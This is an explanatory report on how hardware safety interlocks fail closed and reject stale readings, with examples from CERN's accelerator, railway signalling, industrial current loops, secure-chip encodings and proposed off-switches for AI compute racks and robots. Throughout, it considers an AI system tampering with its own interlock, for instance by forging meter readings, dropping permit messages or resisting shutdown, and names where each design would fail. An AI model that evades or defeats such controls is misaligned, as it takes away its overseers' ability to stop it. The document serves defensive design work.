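# Fail-closed signals and stale-reading rules in hardware safety interlocks for AI systems

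## What does a safety interlock do, and what does "fail closed" mean?

A safety interlock is a device that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. The familiar kind is fitted to the guard around a machine's moving parts. According to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, when someone opens the guard, the power shuts off or disengages and the moving parts stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for these devices, defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other type of device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating under specified conditions, usually for as long as a guard is not closed.

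Particle accelerators use the same idea on a far larger scale, and researchers have proposed it for AI systems, such as chips that stop computing when a licence runs out or robots whose motors run only within limits that the AI cannot change. All these systems have difficulty when information is bad, such as when a wire breaks, a meter freezes, or a message comes late or not at all. An interlock that fails closed refuses permission whenever any of these failures happens. Old information needs a separate rule, because a reading can be correct when taken but useless an hour later. A reading is stale if it is older than the interlock's maximum age, whatever its value.

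Engineers developed most of this theory for random faults. A person with access to the wiring, or an AI system that can send commands to its own switch, can cause faults that aren't random, and some parts of the theory apply to those faults better than others.

### The parts of an interlock

A hypothetical rack of AI chips draws its power through a contactor, a heavy-duty electromagnetic switch. The contactor supplies power only while a meter shows the rack drawing 100 kW or less. That limit could represent the heat the cooling system can remove or an agreed cap on computation.

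The meter is the sensor. The signal path, a cable or network link, carries its reading to the decision logic, which compares the reading with 100 kW. The logic then outputs either a permit, which means the action may proceed, or a denial, which means it may not. This output controls the switch, here the contactor, which physically lets power through or blocks it. The rack is the guarded system.

Real interlocks often combine many sensors. At the Large Hadron Collider, the 27 km particle accelerator at CERN, the inputs cover beam losses, magnet states, power supplies and the readiness of the equipment that dumps the beam. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes each condition as a variable χ that equals 1 when the condition permits operation and 0 otherwise. The overall permit is their logical AND:

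χ_global = χ₁ ∧ χ₂ ∧ … ∧ χ_N

If any condition is 0, the interlock withdraws the permit and requests extraction of the beam. Sakharov calls the formula schematic, since real systems add voting between redundant channels and conditions that apply only in some modes. Even so, its asymmetry matters for security, because an adversary can halt the machine by corrupting a single input but can get a false permit only by corrupting every condition that is at 0 or tampering with the combined output.

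The chain also takes time. Sakharov adds up the time to detect the condition, evaluate it, transmit the signal, move the actuator and bring the physical system to its protected state, and requires that

τ_det + τ_logic + τ_comm + τ_act + τ_phys < τ_avail

where τ_avail runs from the start of the trouble to the point at which the interlock can no longer prevent the harm. Some beam failures reach that point within one or a few turns of the ring, and a turn takes about 90 microseconds. For the very fastest, no chain of sensor, logic and switch is quick enough, and fixed absorbers have to take the beam. A guarded system that does harm on purpose may leave less time than designers would expect from accidents.

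An interlock can't stop an action that has a route around it. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, lists one such failure, in which a gate logs a failed check but the operation goes ahead anyway. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a large language model, requires that the robot's controller not execute the model's raw command just because the authorization program has crashed. Every command to the motors therefore has to pass through that program. The switch's position along the path also matters, because an attacker who controls the low-level motor controller can defeat limits that the planning software sets upstream, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies.

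In *OperAItor* (2026), AI agents run a simulated chemical plant protected by eleven interlocks. Each interlock monitors one process variable and overrides commands to valves or other actuators when that variable reaches a threshold. The interlocks read the simulated physical state directly, while the plant's ordinary controller receives measurements that may be noisy or biased, so a bad sensor can cause controller errors without affecting the interlocks. A real plant would need separate sensors for this, and those can fail too. Even a correct override can be ineffective if, for example, an interlock commands a valve to open fully but a fault in the vent keeps the discharge from rising.

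The plant's interlocks also latch, meaning that after acting they stay in force until the variable has returned to a safe value and an explicit request resets them. The rack needs a latch even more, because opening its contactor drops the draw to zero, and logic that only compared the draw with 100 kW would reconnect the power at once. The rack's contactor therefore stays open until someone resets it. Anyone who can send the reset can restore the power, so the reset input also needs protection.

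### Alarms and stop commands

An alarm might alert an operator that the rack is drawing 130 kW, but the rack would keep drawing it. According to Sakharov, an alarm provides information about the system's state, while an interlock uses that state to limit what can happen next.

A machine controlled by a stop command runs by default and halts only when the command arrives. Machine guards can work partly this way, since ISO requires a stop command when someone opens an interlocking guard while the hazardous parts are moving. If the command has to travel as a pulse down a wire, a break in the wire leaves the machine running. Reversing the signal fixes this, because the machine then runs only while it keeps receiving a permit signal and stops if that signal is lost.

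In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes the reversed arrangement for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. The proposed design is a deadman's switch, a device that stops a machine when a sign of continued approval ceases. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would each hold a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence comes in, and falls by one with every authorized operation. When a circuit's allowance is zero, the piece of essential logic it controls halts.

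Anyone who can cut a line or drop messages can defeat a stop command, and a guarded system that manages part of its own network may be well placed to do so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI systems that actively prevent humans from shutting them down among the possible difficulties for off-switches. If the system instead needs a continuing permit to run, dropping messages shuts it down. To keep it running, an adversary must be able to write an acceptable permit or have access to the logic or the switch.

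### Three meanings of "closed"

The phrase "fail closed" causes trouble because security specialists, electricians and pipe fitters use the word "closed" for different things.

| Field | "Closed" means | A device that fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | access barred | blocks the action |
| Electrical contacts | circuit complete | lets current through |
| Valves | passage shut | stops the flow |

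A rack interlock that fails closed in the security sense thus needs a contactor that fails open in the electrical sense. Such a contactor is usually designed to need no power in its blocking position. Current in its coil holds the contacts together, and a spring separates them when the current stops. Door locks follow the same logic. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that without power, a fail-secure lock is locked and a fail-safe lock is unlocked. A fail-secure lock needs power only to unlock, while a fail-safe lock draws power continually.

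A valve can also fail by staying in its last position. A drawing legend from the Hanford Site, a US government nuclear site, has a symbol for this, "fail last", alongside those for valves that fail open and fail closed. A contactor that behaved this way would keep powering the rack if the interlock broke down while the rack was running, which is when the interlock matters.

"Fail safe" is also ambiguous. In the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, a *fail safe* system stops in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property or life, though the failure may still compromise security. The glossary uses *fail secure* for a system that stays in its secure state when it fails, though the failure may still do damage. Sakharov, writing about accelerators, applies "fail-safe" to the withdrawal of a permit, which a security engineer would call failing closed. From here on, this report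 uses "fail closed" only in the security sense, meaning that the interlock denies permission whenever it or its inputs fail.

### False permits and false denials

An interlock can give a false permit or a false denial. If the contactor stays closed when the rack draws 130 kW, the permit is false because its conditions do not hold. If the contactor opens when the rack draws only 80 kW, the denial is false and a computation stops unnecessarily. Sakharov similarly distinguishes dangerous failures of a protection system from spurious ones, which mainly reduce operating time. The worst dangerous failures are latent, meaning that the protection no longer works but the permit remains, and nobody finds out until the protection is needed.

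Sakharov measures the defence against latent failures by diagnostic coverage, the probability that tests reveal an internal failure before the protection is next needed. This measure is useful for relays that wear out, but much less useful when an adversary can disable the protection and create the need for it a moment later.

Why should doubt count as denial at all? Let p be the probability, given everything the signals show, that the conditions do not hold. Denial is the cheaper choice when

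p × (cost of a false permit) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false denial)

If a false permit is a thousand times as harmful as a false denial, denial is the better choice when p, the probability that conditions are unsafe, exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A meter that has stopped reporting can hardly justify more than 99.9% confidence that conditions are safe. Reliability records can help estimate p for worn relays and broken cables, but an adversary chooses when and where the signal fails, and past failure rates don't help predict that choice.

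When wrongly blocking would do more harm than wrongly permitting, the same inequality favours a permit. arc42 gives the example of a fire exit, where a broken lock should leave the door open because people could be trapped inside, whereas a broken firewall should block all traffic because the hazard is unauthorized access. US rules are consistent with both examples. A federal security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, requires that the failure of a router or firewall not put a system into an unsecure state. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails.

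The default is set for each action, though, and one device can serve two actions. The NIH bulletin describes a door latch that fails closed only for entry. When the power fails, the door stays shut from outside, but pushing the panic bar still opens it from inside. AuthGuard-R similarly separates a robot's ordinary mission commands from a few emergency actions. It rejects an ordinary command if there is an invalid signature, a missing field, stale state or a software error. Emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for human help, come under a separate policy because refusing to act is itself dangerous for some machines.

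False denials are also a security problem. Petrie's stated goals include preventing anyone from using the off-switch to block legitimate use of the chips. If an interlock treats every broken wire as a refusal, anyone who can reach a wire can do this by cutting it.

### What interlocks on AI systems guard

Some proposals put the switch inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. When that work is done, the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity, which is a weaker restriction than denial. Petrie's circuits could also guard the movement of data within a chip. A minimal version would be a switch that sends data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. If the switch did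 not work, the larger computation would come out wrong.

Outside the chip, a switch can cut the power to a whole rack or its external network link. Cutting the power stops the computation, while cutting the link means the computation can continue but can't send its results out over that link.

Where an AI controls machinery, the switch acts on motors, brakes and valves. *From bits to atoms* lists electromechanical brakes and safety-rated emergency-stop circuits as hardware safeguards for robots. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) places analog or embedded circuits close to the actuators, where they limit thrust and movement independently of the AI's reasoning. This layer is meant to keep enforcing its limits even when software agents are compromised, so those agents must not be able to change them.

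Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI can be the controller in a larger system, the process under control, or both. In the chemical plant, the AI is a controller, and the interlocks override its commands. On the rack, the AI is the process under control, since it runs on the rack's power. If software on the rack can also reach the meter or the contactor, the AI is both.

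### How the rack's interlock can go wrong

Suppose the rack is drawing 130 kW, so the right output is a denial. At least six things could prevent that output.

- Cut wire: the cable between meter and logic breaks and the voltage on it drops to zero. Depending on how the designer encoded the signal, zero volts may also be what the meter sends for a draw of 0 kW.
- Short circuit: two conductors touch, and the line takes on a voltage that the meter never sent.
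- Frozen meter: the display stuck at 80 kW this morning, when that was the true figure, and the meter has sent the same value every second since.
- Silent link: the messages have stopped, and the logic has only the last one to go on.
- Wrong limit: someone typed 1,000 kW where 100 belonged, or changed the meter's scale so that 130 kW shows as 13. Every part then works perfectly.
- Forged message: a person with access to the link, or software running on the rack itself, writes a fresh and well-formed reading of 80 kW.

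## How can a signal be encoded so that a fault reads as denial?

The designer's choice of which line states count as a permit determines whether a cut cable between the rack's meter and its logic opens the contactor.

Engineers try to make the permit a signal that a working part has to keep producing and that broken equipment would seldom produce by chance. Every other state of the line means denial.

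Suppose the receiver can distinguish V values and accepts k of them as permits. If a fault is equally likely to put any of the V values on the line, the chance of a false permit is k/V. That is one half for a single wire with two levels, and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit word with one permit value. Real faults produce some values more often than others. A broken wire usually gives zero, a short circuit often gives the full supply voltage, and a failed memory may give all zeros or all ones. A good permit code is therefore also far from those values.

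An adversary who can write any value to the line will write the permit value, however unlikely a fault is to produce it. Preventing that requires a secret key, which none of the codes below uses.

### Energized loops

The simplest active signal is a steady current. In a normally energized loop, a supply drives current through a relay, an electromagnetic switch. Each safety condition has a contact in the loop that stays closed only while the condition holds. The contacts are in series, so any one of them can interrupt the current, and the loop computes the same logical AND as the LHC's interlock. When the current stops, the relay switches off and the contactor opens. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead supply also stops the current.

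Railway signalling relies heavily on this rule. In *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a technical report from the International Union of Railways (UIC), a flowing current releases a safety function and the absence of current locks it, because a relay is more stable in its de-energized position. When a circuit has to use a current to lock something instead, the report calls for a separate check that the relay has reached its locking position.

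A short circuit can carry current past an open contact, depending on where the supply and the relay are. Suppose both are beside the rack's contactor, and a pair of wires runs out to a contact in the meter. If the two wires touch anywhere, they complete the circuit just as the closed contact would, and the relay stays energized. If the supply is at the meter's end instead, the same short diverts the current before it reaches the relay, and the relay drops. UIC therefore warns against putting the relay and the supply at the same end of a cable between two systems.

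A relay can also stick if its contacts weld together. For one common class of signalling relay, UIC requires the circuit to test during normal switching that the relay still drops.

In a track circuit, a supply at one end of a stretch of railway puts a low voltage across the two rails, and current runs along one rail, through a relay at the far end, and back along the other. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails, most of the current takes that shorter path, and the relay drops, which sets the signal to stop. A cut wire or a dead supply also makes the relay drop, so a section with either fault looks occupied. But a relay that fails to drop makes an occupied section look clear, and undetected trains have caused accidents. UIC lists several extra measures to catch such a relay, including pressure-operated contacts on the rail and logic that checks whether neighbouring sections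 become occupied in a plausible order.

A short interruption of the supply can also create a misleading sequence of events, because the relay drops and picks up again as though a train had entered the section and left it. Many railway interlockings use that sequence to unlock the route behind a train, after which the points (the movable rails that direct trains) are free to move. A fault that reads as denial at the signal can therefore help to free the points. For this reason, railways usually monitor the track circuit's supply and block the release of the route if the supply fails. The rack could have the same problem if a second interlock unlocked its cabinet door whenever the power reading fell to zero. The door would then need its own code, because zero would be the dangerous value.

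Sweden applied the energized principle to a signal for car drivers. The E-signal, found where little-used private roads cross a railway, is a lamp powered by the track circuit. It stays lit while no train is coming and goes out 30 to 60 seconds before one arrives, so a blown bulb or a power failure looks like an approaching train. Most drivers know the opposite code, in which a dark crossing signal means that nothing is coming, so every E-signal needs a sign to explain it. A driver who misses the sign may take a dark lamp as permission to cross. Sweden still had about 170 E-signals in 2010 but was phasing them out because they could confuse drivers.

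An energized loop is simple because its signal is a steady current, but a steady current is also easy to imitate. Anyone who can supply current at the relay's end of the loop can keep the relay energized even when the contacts are open.

### Opposed wires and test pulses

A high voltage on a single wire may be a permit or a short circuit to the supply. A second wire that always carries the opposite value helps the receiver tell them apart. If high–low means permit and low–high means denial, the receiver treats high–high and low–low as faults. A cut cable leaves both wires low, and wires that touch each other take the same voltage, so both faults produce an invalid pair. A fault on one wire can turn a denial into an invalid pair but never into a permit, since both wires would have to change in opposite directions. However, a technician who swaps the two wires at a terminal turns a denial into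 a permit.

UIC calls such signals antivalent and describes them as the usual way to send important safety information between signalling systems, provided that the receiving circuit checks that the values are opposed. Some older railway systems saved wires with a 2-out-of-5 code, in which exactly two of five wires are live. Only 10 of the 32 possible combinations are valid, and any fault on one wire leaves one or three wires live, which is invalid.

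CERN sends individual permits to the LHC's interlock controllers over copper links up to 1.2 km long, encoding each permit as a voltage difference between two wires. In the original design, the receiver reliably reads a permit only when the difference is −0.45 volts or lower. A positive or zero difference means denial, and touching wires produce a zero difference. The receiver chip also detects open wires and voltages outside its working range.

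A steady signal can also hide a failed part. A transistor that has failed in its "on" state seems to work until it has to switch off. Test pulses, which briefly change the signal, expose the failure before then.

ZVEI's *24V Interfaces*, a 2022 position paper from the German association of electrical manufacturers, describes several ways to use pulses. A controller can send pulses to a sensor, which passes them back while its condition holds. If the pulses stop, the controller enters its safe state. A return wire stuck at 24 volts can't be mistaken for the permit because a constant voltage contains no pulses. If the sensor is only a switch, a short across it returns the pulses as a closed switch would. Some sensors therefore delay the pulses by a known time before returning them. A short returns them too early, so the controller rejects them. When several sensors are connected in a chain,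 their delays add up, so the total can also reveal wiring mistakes.

Light curtains, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a screen of light beams, usually test themselves. A typical curtain has two outputs, each carrying 24 volts to permit the machine to run. It briefly switches each output off and checks that the voltage drops. The receiver has to ignore these off pulses, or every test would stop the machine. ZVEI recommends that a pulse take up no more than 1% of the interval between pulses. If a curtain pulses its two outputs at different times, ZVEI also recommends an offset of at least twice the pulse length. Then, if the two outputs touch, one keeps the other at 24 volts during its test, and the curtain detects the fault at the next pulse.

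Ignoring the gaps delays the response to a real shutdown. At first, a shutdown on one output looks the same as a test, so the receiver can't act until the gap has lasted longer than a test pulse. Designers have to include that wait in the interlock's total reaction time.

Self-testing only partly protects against an adversary. A light curtain that detects an outside voltage on one output can still stop the machine by switching off the other. If someone can hold both lines high, the curtain can detect the interference but can't send a denial over either line.

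### CERN's permit loops

The LHC's overall permit is a light signal that flashes rapidly at a set frequency. A generator sends it into an optical fibre that runs around the ring, and each controller along the fibre retransmits it only while all the equipment connected to that controller gives its permit. The signal reaches the beam dump system only if every controller lets it through, and the system dumps the beam if it doesn't receive the right frequency. Accelerator laboratories have used this idea since at least the late 1970s, when SLAC in California had "tone loops" to protect its staff.

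If permission is sent as light oscillating at a set frequency, both a dead transmitter, which gives darkness, and a stuck one, which gives steady light, read as denial. Few faults would produce a clean oscillation at the right frequency. Wear also mostly leads to denials. CERN's engineers worry that ageing fibres and electronics will cause unnecessary beam dumps.

Several details of the original design keep a fault inside the loop from creating the frequency.

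- There is only one generator. If each controller made a fresh copy of the signal, a faulty one could produce the frequency by itself and hide a denial from every controller before it.
- The generator runs only while its own signal comes back around the ring. After a single interruption it stops, and the loop stays dead until someone rearms it.
- The arming command starts the generator for 500 microseconds, long enough for the signal to complete the circuit. Holding the command on has no further effect, so a stuck button can't keep the permit alive.

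Each beam has two loops that run in opposite directions, so an interruption reaches the dump system by the shorter route. The two loops use frequencies of 9.375 and 8.375 MHz.

The receiver also needs a tolerance for frequency error. The original design used a 10 MHz signal, which changes between light and dark 100 times in 5 microseconds. A fast detector counted these changes and accepted 95 to 105, while a slower one checked the frequency to within 0.1% over a tenth of a second. A narrower range for the fast detector would have rejected more false signals, but it would also have dumped the beam whenever noise added or removed a few changes. The designers were willing to accept about one needless dump every six years from such noise.

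Operation showed that, even with this encoding, the change from permit to denial can briefly imitate a permit. *Evaluation of an SFP Based Test Loop for a Future Upgrade* (Secondo, Galilée and colleagues, CERN, 2019) reports that the older optical transmitters behave erratically when the signal changes from a frequency to a constant level. The output "rings", or oscillates for a moment, and the ringing can briefly match the permit frequency.

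One tested loop gives denial its own frequency of 920 kHz, about a tenth of the permit's, so the transmitters never have to send a constant level. The loop was run beside the working interlock from July 2017 to October 2018. The analysis covered 31,668 changes from permit to denial, recorded at points around the ring during 1,832 beam dumps. The new loop missed no dump request and detected the denial frequency every time. It also makes faults easier to diagnose, since a signal at neither frequency indicates a fault in the network.

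An explicit denial signal is safe only as an addition to the permit frequency, whose loss must still be enough to dump the beam. A dump system that acted only on the 920 kHz denial signal would depend on a stop command, which a fault could block.

A fault is unlikely to produce these frequencies, but CERN has published them. The loops guard against broken equipment but would not stop someone who could send the right frequencies into the fibre just before the dump system.

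### Live zero on a current loop

The signals described so far carry a yes or a no, but the rack's meter must send a quantity. Industrial sensors commonly do this with a 4–20 mA current loop. The sensor's transmitter adjusts the current so that 4 mA represents the bottom of the measuring range and 20 mA the top. Since the same current flows through the whole loop, the resistance of a long cable doesn't change the reading.

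The 4 mA at the bottom of a 4–20 mA loop's range is a "live zero", which shows that the loop is working even when the measured quantity is zero (Shepard, 2025, *What's the difference between live zero and dead zero?*). A 0–20 mA loop has a "dead zero", because zero current can mean either a true zero or a failure.

Suppose the rack's meter measures from 0 to 200 kW. On a 4–20 mA loop, a draw of P kilowatts gives a current of

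I = 4 + 16 × P/200 mA

so the limit of 100 kW corresponds to 12 mA. On a 0–20 mA loop, the limit corresponds to 10 mA.

| Situation | 0–20 mA loop | 4–20 mA loop with a fault check |
|---|---|---|
| Rack draws 80 kW | 8 mA: permit | 10.4 mA: permit |
| Rack draws 130 kW | 13 mA: denial | 14.4 mA: denial |
| Rack draws 130 kW, wire cut | 0 mA, reads as 0 kW: false permit | 0 mA, fault: denial |
| Rack draws 130 kW, meter frozen at 75 kW | 7.5 mA: false permit | 10 mA: false permit |

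The live zero helps only if the receiver checks for currents below it. At 0 mA, the formula gives a power of −50 kW. A program that converts the current to kilowatts and checks only whether the result exceeds 100 kW will therefore leave the contactor closed.

NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, has a recommendation, NE 43, that standardizes the currents transmitters use to report measurements and faults. *NAMUR basic information*, documentation from the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, lists currents between 3.8 and 20.5 mA as measurements, and currents of 3.6 mA or less or 21 mA or more as fault signals. A transmitter that detects an internal failure can therefore report it by sending a current in either fault range.

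The gaps between the ranges keep small errors from turning a fault into a measurement, but manufacturers set their fault signals at different currents. Shepard gives the example of a temperature transmitter whose low fault signal is 3.6 mA, exactly at the limit. A receiver that measured this current 0.1 mA too high would read 3.7 mA, which falls in the gap between fault and measurement. An interlock should also deny at that reading, and the rack's logic does so if it permits only between 3.8 and 12 mA. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the current edition of the recommendation adds a safety margin for signal detection in control systems and covers how devices behave during startup.

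For the rack, a fault current above 21 mA would cause a denial even without a special check, because it looks like an overload. If a transmitter can signal its own failures either high or low, high is the better choice here. Low is better for a meter on the rack's cooling water, where the flow must be *at least* some minimum. A fault signal of 22 mA would read as 112.5% of the meter's full range, so a simple comparison with the minimum would result in a permit.

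No choice of range would expose the frozen meter, because its 10 mA is a valid code for 75 kW. Only a check on the reading's age or behaviour could do that. Control Global's *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety* (2017) points out that NE 43 doesn't address cyber security. Anyone who can set the current in the loop can deliberately produce any reading, including a safe one.

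### Multi-bit values on a chip

The simplest way to store a permit on a chip is as a single bit, but one flipped bit then turns a denial into a permit. Radiation and electrical noise can flip bits by accident. An adversary may do it on purpose through fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, stores certain important true/false settings as words of several bits. In *multibits.h*, a file of software definitions, the four-bit version is 0110 for true and 1001 for false. The two words differ in every bit. Each contains two ones and two zeros, so a fault that forces all four bits to the same value produces neither word.

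A 4-bit signal that encodes true as 0110 and false as 1001 leaves 14 invalid words, and the designer has to decide how to treat them. The documentation in AMIQ EDA's *Package prim_mubi_pkg* defines a strict and a loose version of each test. The strict test for true accepts only 0110, while the loose test accepts all 16 words except 1001. A permit signal needs the strict test for true, so that an invalid word reads as denial. If true instead means "an alarm is active, so block", the loose test is the safe one, because an invalid word then blocks.

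The difference between the tests is enormous. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability 10⁻³. To turn false into true, all four bits must flip, which has probability

(10⁻³)⁴ = 10⁻¹²

With the loose test, any flip at all is enough, unless the word remains exactly 1001. That has probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻³)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³

The loose test is therefore about four billion times as likely to give a false permit, with the same bits and code. It is even worse than a single bit, which would give a false permit with probability 10⁻³. However, the strict test gives false denials about four times as often as a single bit, because any flip in a stored 0110 causes a denial.

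The figure of 10⁻¹² also depends on the flips being independent. If a fault replaced the whole word with a random one, the strict test would give a false permit 1 time in 16. OpenTitan has versions of up to 32 bits, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 4.3 billion. An adversary's faults may be neither independent nor random. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* warn that advanced attacks can disturb two points on a chip in close succession. They tell designers to assume first that an adversary can change any point at will, then to consider the easier case of forcing values to all zeros or all ones. Multi-bit codes make it harder to produce the permit value by disturbing the chip, but they don't protect against software that can write 0110 to the register.

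The code also protects the signal only while the signal stays encoded. If a circuit compares a long word with the correct value and puts the result on one wire, that wire becomes the new target, as OpenTitan notes about decisions that combine several votes. The rack's contactor eventually needs one current through one coil, so a designer would keep the longer code as far along the path as possible.

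Design tools can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Programs that turn a circuit description into a physical layout try to eliminate redundant parts, and a value stored alongside its opposite looks redundant. OpenTitan warns that the tools may replace the two stored values with a single register that supplies both. One fault would then change both values together, and they would still appear consistent. Designers therefore have to mark such parts so that the tools leave them unchanged.

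### Sparse states and unstable permits

An interlock's logic also has to store its current state. The rack's controller might have seven states, including denied, checking, permitted and locked out. Three bits can encode them, but seven of the eight possible words are then valid, so a single bit flip will usually move the controller from one valid state to another, perhaps from "denied" to "permitted".

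A sparse code has far more possible words than valid states. *sparse-fsm-encode*, a script from lowRISC, the organisation that hosts OpenTitan, draws random words and rejects any that differ from an already chosen word in too few bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. The script also rejects the all-zeros and all-ones words. By default, it encodes seven states in ten bits with a distance of at least five, so 1,017 of the 1,024 possible words are invalid and turning one valid state into another takes at least five bit flips. The script's comments set a minimum distance of three and recommend four or five where security matters.

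A sparse code makes a corrupted state recognizable, but the designer still has to specify how the circuit responds. In the circuit template that the script prints, the branch for invalid states contains only a comment suggesting an error or an alert. In an interlock, that branch should withdraw the permit and keep it withdrawn until a reset.

OpenTitan also gives advice about the timing of the logic. A chip works in steps set by a clock, and registers hold values from one step to the next. Logic that gives a permit should be volatile, meaning that much of the calculation happens after the register, within a single step. A brief disturbance anywhere in that calculation is then likely to spoil the result and prevent the action. Logic that gives a denial should be stable, meaning that its output comes almost directly from a register. A disturbance may briefly disrupt the output, but the register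 still holds the denial and restores it at the next step.

On the rack, this means the controller recalculates the permit from all the conditions at every step but stores a denial. If it stored the permit and recalculated the denial, one disturbance at the wrong moment could leave a false permit in memory long after the disturbance had passed. Even the recommended arrangement can still produce a false permit that lasts one step. A contactor is too slow to respond to a permit that short, but a gate that releases data might respond.

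### Comparisons in software

Two rules that look identical can differ when a reading is damaged. Consider these versions of the rack's limit, where x is the power in kilowatts:

- Deny if x > 100; otherwise permit.
- Permit only if x ≤ 100; otherwise deny.

For a meter reading x, the rules "deny if x > 100, otherwise permit" and "permit if x ≤ 100, otherwise deny" give the same answer for every ordinary number. They differ for NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. A program might produce NaN if someone set the meter's range to zero and the software then divided by that range. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Both x > 100 and x ≤ 100 are therefore false, so the first rule permits and the second denies.

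The second rule, like the energized loop, makes the permit depend on a test that has to succeed. OpenTitan's guidelines similarly recommend that every conditional statement in a circuit description have a safe default, and that access start at the lowest level and increase only with approval. In a program, this means setting the output to denial before reading the meter and changing it only after every check has passed. If an error interrupts the checks, the output is still a denial, but only a watchdog can deal with a program that stops after it has given a permit.

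The upper limit isn't enough by itself, because the cut wire's −50 kW also satisfies x ≤ 100. The rack needs a condition with two ends, such as

permit only if 0 ≤ x ≤ 100

This rejects NaN, the negative reading from a cut wire and any overload. A real meter would need a small allowance below zero for measurement error, for example down to −2.5 kW, which corresponds to 3.8 mA, the bottom of NE 43's measuring range.

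Earlier steps in the program can still undo this. Programmers sometimes replace negative readings with zero to tidy a display. If they do this before the check, the cut wire's −50 kW becomes 0 kW and the interlock permits. Some standard functions that return the larger of two numbers ignore NaN, so the same step can also turn NaN into zero. Compilers have speed settings that assume NaN never occurs, and under these settings a compiler may treat the two rules as interchangeable. The range check therefore belongs before any tidying, ideally on the raw current, and the programmer has to turn those settings off for the code that contains it.

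## How does an interlock know that a reading is stale?

A reading of 80 kW that was correct a minute ago still passes every check in the rack's program, even if the rack has since started a new job and now draws 130 kW. The interlock therefore needs separate evidence of the reading's age.

How long a reading stays useful depends on how fast the measured quantity can change. If the rack's draw can rise by at most r kilowatts per second, a reading of P kilowatts guarantees a draw within the limit for

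t = (100 − P)/r

seconds after the measurement. When r is 10, a reading of 80 kW is good for 2 seconds and a reading of 98 kW for only 0.2 seconds. A designer who wants a single maximum age of half a second would have to refuse any reading above 95 kW, and would need a little more margin for the time the contactor takes to open.

The value of r has to come from something the guarded system can't change, such as the physical limits of its power supply. Records of how the rack usually behaves are a poor guide when software on the rack decides when to start a job. Some chip designs measure a reading's age by counting operations instead of time.

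### Held values

Many control systems keep the last good value when a new one fails to arrive. This stops a figure on a display from vanishing when one message is lost, but in an interlock it defeats the rule that a stale reading means denial.

Suppose a network gateway between the rack's meter and the logic stores the latest reading and passes it on ten times a second. If the meter's cable breaks when the reading is 80 kW, the gateway keeps sending 80 kW at the same rate. A live zero on the cable would let the gateway detect the break, but the logic receives only the gateway's output, which neither stops nor includes an invalid code.

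To prevent this, the meter can attach to each reading either the time of measurement or a counter that only the meter advances. Every device along the path must pass that value on unchanged, so that a held reading gets older with each copy. If the gateway puts a new time on each copy, the age resets to zero and the interlock can't detect that the reading is stale.

Smoothing causes a milder form of the same problem, since an average mixes old readings with new ones. If the power draw jumps from 80 to 130 kW, an average of the last ten readings doesn't pass 100 kW until five new readings have come in. At ten readings a second, that delays the denial by about half a second.

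### Timestamps, counters, watchdogs and nonces

Computer security has a similar problem with remote attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence of its condition, such as what software it is running. The receiver has to check that the evidence doesn't date from before someone tampered with the device. RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, compares several ways to do this. It also points out that the device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so the receiver can only set a maximum age for the evidence it accepts.

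The most direct method is a signed timestamp, which the receiver subtracts from the current time. This requires two clocks that agree and that nobody can tamper with. RFC 9334 gives the example of secure areas inside processors, many of which have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. If the meter's clock runs ten seconds fast, a reading that is ten seconds old looks new. A reading can even appear to come from the future, and a program that checks only for ages above the maximum will accept it. Like the power reading, the age needs a condition with two ends:

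permit only if 0 ≤ age ≤ maximum age

with a small allowance below zero for ordinary clock error.

A sequence counter needs no clock. The sender numbers its messages, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen or that comes out of order. This catches repeated messages and reveals missing ones, but it doesn't detect a uniform delay, because messages that are all a minute late can still arrive in order. If the counter restarts from zero after a power failure, the receiver will also accept old messages again.

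A watchdog timer at the receiver detects when messages stop arriving. Each acceptable message restarts the timer, and the interlock denies permission if the timer runs out. A slowly growing delay can get past a watchdog even when it is combined with a counter. Suppose the meter sends a reading every 100 milliseconds and a congested gateway passes one on every 101. The readings arrive in order, and the gaps between them stay well below a watchdog limit of 300 milliseconds, but after an hour the readings are about 36 seconds old when they arrive.

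The receiver can limit how old an accepted signature can be by sending a nonce, which is an unpredictable number, and timing the reply. The sender signs the nonce together with the reading. Since the sender couldn't have known the nonce earlier, the signature must be newer than the request. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common way to show freshness in attestation.

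The reading inside the answer can still be older than the question. RFC 9334 describes a device that records values when it starts up and stores them until it has a network connection and a nonce to sign. If the receiver trusts the sender to report how long it has held the value, it can calculate an upper limit on the age:

age ≤ (time of answer − time of question) + holding time

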